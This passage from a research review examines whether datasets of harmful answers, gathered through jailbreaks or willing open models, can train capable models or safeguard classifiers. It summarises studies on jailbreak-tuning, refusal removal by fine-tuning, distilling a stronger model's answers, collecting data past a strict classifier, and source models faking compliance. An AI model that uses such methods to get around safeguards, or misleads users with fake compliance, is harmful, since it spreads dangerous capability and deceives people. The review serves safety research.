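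People without such equipment can use large open models through a hosting company, but the company can monitor them and restrict their access, which removes much of the advantage of an open model. Those who want full control therefore have to use smaller models, so the willing models available to them are still noticeably weaker. This disadvantage is temporary, though. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year or less.

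### A lag of months compared with the loss from a jailbreak

A willing model gives worse answers than a jailbroken closed one only if its lag behind closed models lowers quality more than the jailbreak does. Results from Zhu and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, answered 83.3% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6, released three months later, scored 85.9% without a jailbreak but averaged 70.9% across 28 jailbreaks.

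On that test, the average jailbreak reduced accuracy far more than using a model three months older did. The same was true on the DNA-cloning test, since the two models had identical scores there without a jailbreak. With the best jailbreak, however, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy when it had its maximum allowance for thinking. A loss of that size at the normal setting would leave the two models about level on GPQA Diamond.

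These are two models from one company, and three months of progress may bring larger gains at other times or on other tasks. A lag of a few months mattered much more on the hard Chrome tasks, for example. But on ordinary scientific questions, a model that is three months behind and answers without a jailbreak could plausibly match or beat a jailbroken leading model. A collector would then lose little by avoiding well-protected models, whose safeguards would do little to limit the dataset's quality.

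### Kimi K3.1 Pro and removing the capability itself

Users can remove refusals from open-weight models, so Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking in the first place. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from mid-training, a stage after initial pre-training, and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, while keeping the model's general coding skills.

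The effect was modest. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures, so it failed twice as often. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the overall limits of cyber capability.

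A gap in a model's knowledge is harder to undo than a refusal. Someone who uncensors Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model that will attempt a cyberattack but is worse at it than it could have been. They would then have to teach it the missing skills, which requires good data on the subject. Moonshot has deliberately made its model an example of the premise that willing models are less capable, but only for cyberattacks.

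The approach probably works less well when a dangerous skill depends on a useful one. Finding flaws in software depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot chose to keep, and this may be why the filtered model still scores 81%. Subjects that rely more on specialized facts might be easier to remove without making the model less useful for other tasks.

The approach also protects only models whose developers adopt it. GLM-5.3 was already available when Moonshot announced its filtered model, so anyone looking for a model that would answer questions about hacking could use GLM-5.3 instead.

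## Whether a model trained on the data inherits its flaws

Harmful fine-tuning can get a model to use knowledge it used to withhold, or teach it something new. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that a model trained on poor answers gives poor answers. This could be false when the model already has the knowledge, since the examples only need to show compliance, but true when the examples have to supply the knowledge.

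Most experiments mix the effects of removing refusals and teaching harmful knowledge, but some designs separate them. If the training data contains no harmful information, the model must already have had any harmful knowledge it shows after training. If a model complied with every request before training, removing refusals can't explain an improvement in its answers.

### Unlocking with a few examples

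In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful pairs from a collection that Anthropic had published in 2022. They tested the models on 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how fully it carried out the request, and the table gives the share of answers that scored a 5.

| Harmful training pairs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
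|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 pairs worked barely better than 10, and for Llama 2, 100 worked no better than 50. If the models had been learning harmful knowledge from the pairs, adding more pairs should have kept helping.

In a cleaner test from the same study, the researchers wrote ten examples with no harmful content, which trained the model only to be obedient. At the most effective training length, these raised the share of top scores to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2. Those models can't have inherited errors from harmful answers, because the examples contained none. Even ordinary instruction data weakened refusals somewhat. After one pass through either of two popular harmless datasets, the share rose from about 5% to between 24% and 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under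 1% to between 12% and 16% for Llama 2.

Refusals in the training data did matter a great deal. As a possible defence, Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the 100 harmful pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten refusals cut the rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 72.1%, and 100 cut it to 23.0%. Refusals left in the dataset are therefore probably a worse problem than wrong answers for someone who only wants a model to comply with harmful requests.

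These models are long out of date, and the judge scored whether answers violated a usage policy without checking whether they would work. The study is good evidence that poor data can make a model comply, but it gives little information about the quality of the answers.

### Jailbreak-tuning and newer models

Murphy and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their 100 harmful examples came from a public 2023 dataset, so the answers were older than nearly all the models trained on them.

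After ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o scored only about 0.35 out of 1 on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tried jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak. The most effective version produced scores near the maximum for every model in the main comparison. Both methods used harmful examples from the same dataset, so better source answers can't explain the improvement. The low score under ordinary fine-tuning must have come largely from GPT-4o's remaining tendency to refuse or hold back, which someone collecting the data could easily have mistaken for bad data.

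The fine-tuned models also did better than models that were jailbroken but not fine-tuned. Several strong jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. A low score under a jailbreak therefore doesn't limit what the same model could write after training.

Murphy and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the MMLU exam to see whether jailbreak-tuning had damaged their general knowledge. Three scored about as well as before. GPT-4.1 mini scored lower, but it did so after every kind of fine-tuning they tried, so the harmful answers may not have been the cause.

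Neither measure shows whether the models inherited errors. StrongREJECT does not check correctness, and the researchers acknowledge that MMLU is only a proxy for harmful capabilities. A model could keep its knowledge of history and law while picking up mistakes on the few subjects that the harmful examples covered. The researchers also relied mainly on a single dataset, so they did not compare models trained on good harmful answers with models trained on bad ones.

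### One mechanism for many kinds of harm

A 2026 study of models' internal workings helps explain why so few examples are enough. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* looked for the weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. The researchers collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of three open-weight models and gave each weight W a score:

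I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is −log p, the quantity that fine-tuning reduces, calculated for a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes L by roughly −I(W), so a strongly negative score I(W) means that the harmful answer would become less likely without that weight. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, was enough to make the models give far fewer harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. Most of their ordinary abilities survived. When the researchers also disabled refusals, a pruned model often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Yet pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous.

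Removing weights identified using malware answers also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. If harmful fine-tuning acts mainly on these shared weights, training on examples of one kind of harm would lead a model to produce other kinds too, and the accuracy of any particular answer would hardly matter. The point about accuracy is an inference, because the researchers did not compare models trained on correct and incorrect harmful answers.

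Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples restored most of the lost behaviour. Most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning, since a few examples could not have replaced it. But in some cases, the retrained models copied the structure of a harmful answer without providing any usable content.

A collector who counted compliant answers would miss this failure. The experiment used damaged models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it may be weak evidence of how often an intact model fails in the same way. The researchers also claim only that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, not sufficient, because a model with only those weights does not work at all.

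### Style and coherence

A model learns from its training examples how to write as well as whether to comply. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) warn that a model fine-tuned to stop refusing also learns the other characteristics of its training data. They were studying whether models attempt to persuade people of harmful ideas, and worried that training might produce a model that would argue for any position, but badly. They consider this risk greatest when the training answers come from a much weaker model than the one being trained.

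This warning comes from people with experience of the method, but they did not measure the loss. They used a modified training procedure that they say avoids the problem, and GPT-4o's refusals on five groups of clearly harmful topics fell from between 9% and 39% to at most 2%. Their benchmark counts attempts to persuade, successful or not, so it could not have detected a less persuasive model. They point to separate tests with people for that.

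Some models need examples before they can answer properly. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned a pre-trained but unaligned Llama 2 model to classify the sentiment of short texts. The model then responded to harmful requests with single words or other meaningless replies, which made it appear safer than an aligned model. When harmful examples made up 2% of the training data, it began to write complete harmful answers.

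The researchers partly blame the sentiment data, in which every target answer is one word. Only the harmful examples showed the model how to respond to a question in full sentences. Harmless conversations might have done this too. When the researchers instead trained the model on GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions, its replies to such questions became much longer and more informative.

This result qualifies the case for unlocking but doesn't contradict it. The chat models that Qi and colleagues used could already hold a conversation, so they only had to learn to comply. A model without chat training also has to learn what an answer looks like. Readable answers matter more for this than correct ones, so a dataset full of fragments or gibberish from a bad jailbreak could make it much harder.

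### The size and number of source models

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* comes closer to directly testing whether the source model matters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to harmless questions. People wrote the answers in one version of the training data, and one or more models wrote them in the others. These source models were small (about 7 to 10 billion parameters), medium (70 to 123 billion) or large (at least 400 billion where the size is public).

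They then sent the trained models harmful requests combined with jailbreaks. A Llama model rated each response's harmfulness and quality from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses that scored at least 4 for harmfulness, followed by the average quality of all responses.

| Source of the training answers | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.0%, quality 4.46 | 14.1%, quality 3.56 |
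| People | 54.5%, quality 2.70 | 48.4%, quality 3.08 |
| One small model | 66.3%, quality 4.39 | 64.1%, quality 4.30 |
| Several small models | 59.4%, quality 4.10 | 39.6%, quality 3.81 |
| One medium model | not tested | 21.9%, quality 3.69 |
| Several medium models | not tested | 28.8%, quality 3.69 |
| One large model | not tested | 30.1%, quality 3.69 |
| Several large models | not tested | 50.8%, quality 4.16 |

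Training the larger model on answers from a single small model made it most compliant and also gave it the highest quality score. This seems to contradict the idea that training a strong model on a weak model's answers makes it weak. Using several source models instead of one reduced harmful answers when the sources were small but increased them when they were medium or large. The researchers suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals about safety, but did not test this.

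The quality scores cover refusals as well as harmful answers, which limits what they show about the harmful answers themselves. Across versions of the 70-billion-parameter model, excluding the one trained on human answers, average quality never falls as the share of harmful responses rises. This may be only because the judge rated full answers higher than refusals in this test. If so, a high average would mean that the model complied more often, and would be little evidence of how well it wrote its harmful answers.

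Human-written data had a clearer effect. It made both models more harmful but lowered the quality of their responses. The human answers were on average about a third as long as the synthetic ones, and the trained models may have learned to write short answers too. Part of the difference in quality could also come from the judge being biased toward model-written text. In another of the study's experiments, an untuned copy of the judge rated human summaries of news articles more than a point below those written by models. But bias can't account for the whole difference, because one harmful answer from a model trained on human data was a list of 52 nearly identical items.

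This study used only harmless training data. It suggests that a model inherits the style of its training answers, and that a small source model does not necessarily make that style worse. Because the judge did not check facts, the study does not show whether the model also inherits mistakes.

### Training on wrong answers

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) tests the effect of mistakes by fine-tuning GPT-4o on data with varying shares of incorrect answers. Before fine-tuning, the model gave nearly perfect results in every subject tested. With only 10% incorrect data, its technical performance and safety dropped sharply. The researchers put the danger zone at between 10% and 25% incorrect data, beyond which performance could deteriorate by an order of magnitude or more. When less than half of the data was correct, the models became "catastrophically unreliable."

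This is the strongest evidence here that flaws pass from the data to the model. GPT-4o already knew the right answers, so the training must have displaced or suppressed that knowledge. By this standard, many jailbroken datasets would be far too flawed. Even for the hypothetical source model that was both resistant and capable, 40% of the compliant answers were vague, wrong or fake. Vague answers may do less damage than false ones, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

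The finding is hard to reconcile with the MMLU results of Murphy and colleagues unless the conditions differed in an important way. They fine-tuned their models on only 100 harmful examples, and MMLU mostly covers other subjects. A small dataset might make a model comply with harmful requests before overwriting much of what it knows, while longer training on a larger dataset would also teach it the errors. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* concludes that less fine-tuning is usually safer than more. The same explanation fits the comparison by Kabir and Tiganj, in which longer training on harmful pairs increased compliance but reduced capability.

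The drop in safety is an instance of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly flawed data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Subtle errors were especially damaging, which is a concern when the source model fakes compliance, because a convincing fake answer consists of subtle errors. A model trained on many fake answers might learn to mislead its own user, although none of these studies tested that.

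Emergent misalignment appears to be distinct from ordinary harmful compliance. In a pruning experiment, removing the weights that produce harmful answers did not prevent it, but removing a different small set did. The pruned models could still learn the narrow bad behaviour. Someone could therefore train a model on this data that complies as intended but also becomes less reliable in general.

### Teaching a model what it lacks

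In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues published the most direct test of whether training data teaches a model harmful skills. They took open-weight models that already complied with every request, trained them on answers from various sources, and measured whether they got better at eight harmful technical tasks. Any improvement therefore couldn't come from removing refusals.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

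PGR = (F − W) / (S − W)

W and F are the weak model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and S is the score of a strong model. Suppose a weak model scores 2, a strong one scores 6, and fine-tuning raises the weak model to 4. Fine-tuning has then recovered (4 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 50%, of the gap. If the weak model fell to 1.5, the result would be −12.5%. If it rose to 7, above the strong model, the result would be 125%. In the study, S was the score of a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers averaged the results over the eight tasks. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below use anchored comparison.

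When the weak models trained on their own answers, the gain was small or negative, so practice in writing that kind of answer was not enough to improve them much. Training a model on data from one that is no better should therefore help very little, as the fourth premise predicts.

Public textbooks did no better, even though they provided more text than the strong model did. But the textbooks were at school and undergraduate level, and the model trained on them as continuous text instead of as questions and answers. More advanced public texts in a more suitable format might have taught it more.

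Training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did help, although the main set contained only harmless material from a related field. It recovered 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B, the model that gained most, and 24.7% for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The keyword rubric put the figure for Llama 3.3 70B at 61.5%, but that rubric misses most planted errors, so 38.8% is more credible.

The researchers tested whether the trained model had only learned to sound like Claude, and whether the judge had rewarded the resemblance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmless answers from six areas at varying distances from the target subject. Answers from the closest area recovered 33.7% of the gap and those from the next closest 28.6%, while the other four recovered between 7.4% and 16.9%. The answers were similar in length and format, so style alone can't explain the difference. The researchers also controlled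 the length of the trained models' answers, because the judge tended to treat longer answers as more detailed.

What the model learned is less certain. The harmless answers did not contain solutions to the harmful tasks, so the model must have combined them with something it already knew or acquired a general skill that carried over. The researchers call this "elicitation," which usually means drawing out an existing ability. Even in this experiment, then, teaching a model a new ability overlaps with unlocking one it already has. Either way, the gain depended on having a better source.

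Teaching also takes far more data than removing refusals. The main dataset covered 5,000 harmless items. Performance on some tasks levelled off after 500 examples, but on others it kept improving up to 10,000. The scarcity of harmful answers therefore matters more for teaching. At the hypothetical resistant model's 2.4% yield, 100 useful answers would take about 4,200 requests and 5,000 would take about 208,000. A jailbreak that raised the yield to 48% would reduce these to about 210 and 10,400. A company is much more likely to notice someone collecting 5,000 answers than 100.

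### Source capability against harmful content

A harmful-response dataset is worth using for training only if harmful answers teach a model more than harmless ones. To compare them, Kaunismaa and colleagues used similar methods to build a harmful and a harmless dataset from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They removed harmful examples that overlapped with the test tasks so the model could not simply memorize the solutions. In a separate experiment, they kept the content harmless and changed the source model. The table's results are all for Llama 3.3 70B, and the formula uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model.

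| Source model | Training answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful | 50.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, built in a similar way | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, main dataset | 38.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Harmless, same subjects as the main dataset | 71.1% |

Harmful content added about 17 percentage points. Moving to Claude 4 Opus, released less than a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added about 32 points without any harmful content. On one task, the model trained on Opus's answers recovered about 180% of the gap, so it did considerably better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself.

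The formula behind the 71.1% still uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, so the figure does not mean that Llama came within 30% of Opus. The share would presumably be lower if measured against Opus. The researchers also did not report a harmful dataset from Opus. Such a dataset might have done better still, so harmful content may remain valuable to someone who can get it from the best model.

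A capable source matters more for teaching than harmful content does, at least across this range of models. This supports the fourth premise, since better answers produced a better trained model and a weak model's own answers produced almost no gain. But it weakens the conclusion people draw from that premise. Harmless requests don't require a jailbreak, so a collector who uses them avoids both the refusals and any damage a jailbreak does to the answers. Even if jailbroken data is as poor as the pessimistic argument suggests, a weaker model could still learn a good deal from a stronger model's answers to harmless requests.

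The evidence comes from eight tasks in one technical field. Because anchored comparison misses many mistakes, the trained model may have repeated errors from its source without losing points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote some of the reference answers, which might favour a model trained on its output. But that bias would not explain why Opus did better as a source, and the large difference between subjects suggests the learning was real.

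### Defences and their limits

Safeguards on the source model reduced what the weaker model learned. Restricting the training data to harmless answers cut the recovered share of the gap by about a third, from 50.9% to 33.7%. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe this as some protection, but the later gain from Claude 4 Opus was larger than this reduction.

A strict filter can block many harmless requests without stopping a model from learning from the data that gets through. When the researchers tried to collect their main dataset from Anthropic's demonstration system with constitutional classifiers, it refused 99.92% of the requests, even though they were harmless. They still obtained 4,035 pairs with a different set of harmless questions. Training on these recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for the main type of dataset from Claude 3.6 Sonnet without the classifiers. The two datasets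 differed in more than the filter, so the higher figure does not show that filtering helped.

If only closely related material teaches a model much, as the steep drop between subjects suggests, a company could restrict a fairly narrow area instead of all of science. The researchers suggest reserving capabilities in that area for vetted users, or requiring customers to prove their identity, as banks do. But each request looks innocent, so the company would have to judge the customer or the overall pattern of use. Students and small laboratories would bear much of the inconvenience. The restrictions would also cover only the companies that adopted them, and someone could collect the data from a capable open-weight model instead.

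Before releasing an open-weight model, developers could fine-tune it on a stronger model's answers and measure how much more dangerous it becomes. Kaunismaa and colleagues recommend that such tests allow for future improvements in the strongest models, which is hard to do in advance. A test of Llama 3.3 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the source would have shown training recovering 38.8% of the gap. Training on answers from Claude 4 Opus recovered 71.1%, but by the time that model was available, the developer could no longer withdraw the weights.

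## Limits of the data for building and testing safeguards

People who build safeguards also need harmful examples, to train classifiers that detect them. As models become safer, they produce fewer of these examples, which *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) calls a paradox. But defenders can often use an example that would be worthless to an attacker. A filter should recognize a malware tutorial whether or not the code runs, so errors in the answer do little damage. A lack of variety, wrong labels and an artificial style are more damaging, because a classifier can learn to recognize those patterns instead of harm.

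### Faults in the prompts

Every harmful-response dataset starts with a list of requests, and language models wrote many of the lists. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, one of the most widely used lists, are for bomb-making instructions (about 5%). Another model-written list includes the question "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" but gives no symptoms, so the question can't be answered. A third, MaliciousInstruct, includes a request for ideas about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed.

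Human-written lists have similar faults. One called MasterKey includes requests for classified information about nuclear weapons, which models presumably never saw in training. A collection of 38,961 conversations between crowd workers and language models is much larger, but nobody had filtered it for repetition, vagueness or unanswerable questions.

These faults can bias a benchmark in either direction. If a request isn't really forbidden, the test may count an ordinary answer as a successful jailbreak. If a request is unanswerable, even a perfect jailbreak gets nothing useful from the model.

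AdvBench also repeats many requests that aren't about bombs. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) scored the similarity of every pair of requests. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to another one. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench, another popular list, had far fewer duplicates, at 16% with the 0.85 threshold. Short requests that begin with the same words may score as similar even when they ask for different things, so the results at the lower threshold probably overstate the repetition.

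Duplicates are especially harmful when researchers divide a list into training and test sets. If a random 80% of AdvBench goes into the training set, the chance that all 24 bomb requests land there is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%. In nearly every split, the test set would therefore contain near-duplicates of training requests, and the classifier's score would overstate how well it handles new ones.

Golchin and Wetter also found that the two lists contain wording real attackers would rarely use. Phrases such as "without getting caught" recur, and many requests state a criminal purpose outright. A classifier trained on these requests could learn to react to the vocabulary. It would then do well on benchmarks with the same vocabulary, miss attackers who avoid it, and perhaps block a novelist or a fraud investigator who uses it innocently.

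The StrongREJECT team tried to build a better list by choosing six categories of harm that five companies all prohibited and keeping only distinct prompts that leading models of the time refused. A list selected this way can't reveal harms that developers overlooked, because those models already refused its prompts. The team wrote 70% of the 313 prompts and took about 10% from AdvBench. Such reuse is common. Golchin and Wetter counted more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives.

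### A chain of reuse

Researchers reuse answers as well as prompts, as in the data for *SafeAligner*, a 2024 defence. *SafeAligner* trains one model on safe answers and another on harmful ones, then uses the difference between their word predictions to push a third model toward safe text. The 1,171 queries came from six existing lists. The harmful answers came from Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on the 100 *Shadow Alignment* pairs, whose answers an older OpenAI model had written.

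*Shadow Alignment* supplied 500 of those queries, which GPT-4 had written. Another 145 came from MaliciousInstruct and MasterKey, and 390 came from a list called DAN, apparently the same list that contained the cancer question. If it is the same list, nearly half the queries came from lists that the StrongREJECT team had criticized. The final answers depend on several earlier models, including the one that wrote the question, the one that supplied the examples of compliance, and Llama-3-8B.

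A fault in a query can pass down such a chain because the next model still has to answer the query. If the query lacks a necessary detail, a model trained to comply will probably answer vaguely or make something up, and the dataset then records that as a harmful answer. Style can also pass down. Llama-3-8B's answers averaged 184 to 272 tokens, depending on the category, about as short as the *Shadow Alignment* answers.

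Six people cut the results to 628 items, working in three pairs that each reviewed a third of the material. A pair dropped an item if both members judged it invalid and discussed it if they disagreed. They checked that the harmful answers were harmful and the safe ones safe, which could catch refusals and wrong labels but not factual errors or a uniform style. This was probably sufficient for *SafeAligner*, which only needs the data to show which words a compliant answer is likely to contain.

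A filter trained on the 628 items could separate the safe answers from the harmful ones almost perfectly by length, without learning anything about harm. The safe answers, which GPT-4 wrote, average only about 15 to 21 tokens, roughly a tenth of the length of the harmful ones.

### Helpful-only models and wrong labels

Developers can avoid much of this by using a helpful-only model. For *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) used one to create training data for monitors, which flag harmful requests or dangerous actions by AI agents. Roger works at Anthropic, and Martin is in its fellowship program.

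The model wrote conversations about chemical and cyber harm, some that a monitor should block and some that it should allow. The same ten invented users appear in both groups, so a classifier can't separate the groups by who is asking. The assistant complies in the conversations that should be blocked, so the classifier can learn from harmful answers as well as harmful requests.

Even a fully willing model can produce wrong labels, because it may write a harmless conversation when the researchers wanted a harmful one. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a study from Apple, treats all labels assigned during generation as weak and cleaning as essential. Martin and Roger had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade each conversation, and compared the grades with the intended labels. Filtering cut 53,333 conversations to 46,623, a loss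 of about 13%. In *SafeAligner*, the loss was 46%, although its reviewers applied a different standard.

The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. All 53,333 conversations came from 200 brief scenarios, an average of about 267 per scenario. Different users and wording add some variety, but a kind of attack missing from the scenarios is probably missing from the whole dataset.

Strategic dishonesty can also cause wrong labels, though whether a label is wrong depends on what it is used for. A filter should usually block convincing but fake weapons instructions, so labeling them harmful is not a problem. In a benchmark that tests whether judges can recognize useful answers, the same label would be an error. If 10% of the answers marked as useful were fakes, a perfect judge would agree with only 90% of those labels.

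Data from a related subject can partly make up for a shortage. Martin and Roger tested monitors on transcripts of AI agents, some of which had taken dangerous actions that nobody requested. Training only on conversations about cyber harm gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. When the researchers had some transcripts, adding cyber conversations kept helping even when there were 14 times as many conversations as transcripts.

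But narrow training data also taught the monitors to flag harmful content even when they were asked about something else. After training on cyber harm, one monitor flagged chemical harm and misinformation, though it was told to look only for cyberattacks. When asked whether the user was French, a trained monitor still answered yes for inputs containing the kinds of harm it had seen in training. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both faults.

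### Uncensored models

Researchers without a helpful-only model can use an uncensored one. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* used one with seven billion parameters to write 100 questions in each of ten categories. The researchers removed questions that were too similar, unrealistic or hard to understand, and kept 50 per category. The model then generated five answers to each question, and OpenAI's moderation filter classified 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful.

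Each category started with 250 answers, and that filter kept 225 for self-harm instructions but only 46 for threatening harassment. Two people checked 400 of the accepted answers and agreed that all were harmful, so the filter seems to have let in little harmless text. The researchers do not report checking the 1,143 rejected answers. In the StrongREJECT comparison of judges, OpenAI's filter missed much of what people considered harmful, so the dataset probably lost some good examples, and the remaining ones may be unusually easy to recognize.

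The researchers also tested whether using artificial text had affected their results. They had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and the filter still classified 184 as harmful. They then gave nine chat models both versions inside nine harmless tasks, such as translation, and counted the tasks that led to harmful output. Each model's average count differed by no more than about 0.1 between the two versions. GPT-5.2, for instance, averaged 3.27 tasks with real posts and 3.20 with rewritten ones.

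This is good evidence that artificial style made little difference to that benchmark. But each rewritten post kept the content of a real one, whereas the uncensored model invented the content of the main dataset. The comparison therefore can't show whether the invented examples resemble the harmful material people actually write.

Artificial toxic text worked less well as training data than text written by people. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used models with their refusals removed to turn neutral sentences into toxic ones. They then trained a small model on the pairs to make toxic sentences neutral, and tested it on toxic sentences written by people. On a measure combining neutral tone, preserved meaning and fluency, the small model scored 0.481 when trained on human-written toxicity and between 0.428 and 0.459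 when trained on model-written toxicity. The latter score fell to between 0.322 and 0.362 when the source sentences were reviews that were already negative.

The researchers mainly blame a narrow vocabulary. One model used its most frequent swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice the count for the most common swear word in the human data. However, the number of different insults predicts the results poorly. One of the datasets based on negative reviews contained 386, almost as many as the 390 in the human data, yet the model trained on it scored 0.338. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the low scores for the review-based datasets largely to distorted meaning. The human-written training data also had an advantage because it came from the same collection as the test.

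### Activation steering

Deshpande and colleagues tested activation steering as another way to get bad examples. This method adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it generates text, which pushes the text toward a chosen quality. They studied toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness (giving answers that a supplied document contradicts or does not support). Producing examples of these does not require dangerous technical knowledge, so the results may not apply to subjects such as weapons.

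The researchers replaced the bad examples in existing detector training sets with steered ones and left the good examples unchanged. They also made a version with bad examples from adversarial prompting, which is close to jailbreaking. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random bad answer as worse than a random good one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Type of bad answer | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples |
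|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The original examples worked best in every case. For sycophancy, replacing them with prompted examples reduced the score by about 0.2. Data that resembles jailbroken answers can therefore be a poor substitute even when the answers don't need to be correct.

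Steering beat prompting on three of the four qualities, but the difference for hallucination was only 0.002. The table also gives steering an advantage, because it compares the best of at least 28 steered datasets with a single prompted one. Only 41 of the 136 steered datasets did better than prompting.

Most of them failed because of a trade-off. Stronger steering produced the intended quality more reliably, but made the text less coherent and usually made the answers more alike. Datasets that scored highest on the intended quality tended to train worse detectors. The researchers therefore recommend judging a dataset by the harmonic mean of success S, coherence C and diversity D, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

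H = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of about 0.25, so two good scores can't make up for a very bad one. The measure is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the detectors' performance was at most 0.49 in the main experiments.

A more capable source model did not help. On the combined measure, a model with seven billion parameters did significantly better than one with 32 billion in eight of 16 comparisons, and significantly worse in two. These results come from a single model family, but they contrast with the experiments on teaching a model new skills, where a more capable source made a large difference. Steering also often made the small model's answers shorter and the large model's longer, so a detector could again learn to recognize length instead of harm.

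### Rejected answers for safety training

For safety training with pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Chae and colleagues obtained the rejected ones from aligned models with a technique called Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection, which overrides a refusal while the model is writing. The model's normal refusal to the same prompt served as the preferred answer. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

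L = −log σ( (β/T) log p(refusal) − (β/T′) log p(harmful answer) − γ )

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each answer, T and T′ are the lengths of the two answers, β and γ are constants, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. L falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Dividing by length stops a long harmful answer from outweighing a short refusal because it has more words. As in ordinary fine-tuning, no term depends on whether the harmful answer is correct, but that matters much less here because the model is learning to avoid the answer instead of reproducing it.

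The researchers used 2,000 harmful prompts and kept only pairs in which a classifier judged the refusal safe and the other answer unsafe. They trained Alpaca and Mistral-7B on data from several attacks. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers, averaged over four sets of requests.

| Source of the rejected answers | Alpaca | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | about 37% | 35.4% |
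| Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Attack that suppresses refusals internally, fluent text | 12.2% | not tested |
| Attack with often truncated or ungrammatical text | 10.5% | 41.2% |
| Attack with often theatrical text | 31.4% | 18.7% |

Mistral-7B became more harmful after training on rejected answers from the attack whose answers often broke off or used bad grammar. The model may have learned to avoid bad grammar instead of harmful content. But data from the same attack worked well on Alpaca, and theatrical answers did almost as well as natural ones on Mistral-7B, so style alone doesn't explain the results. The number of usable pairs left after filtering may also have differed between attacks.

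The training barely affected the models' general ability, with scores on three standard tests changing by at most 0.2 percentage points. However, Chae and colleagues left Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 out of this experiment because those models were already too well aligned to show much benefit. The results therefore apply to small, weakly protected models, and it is uncertain how much such data would improve a leading model.

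### Whether defenders have an advantage

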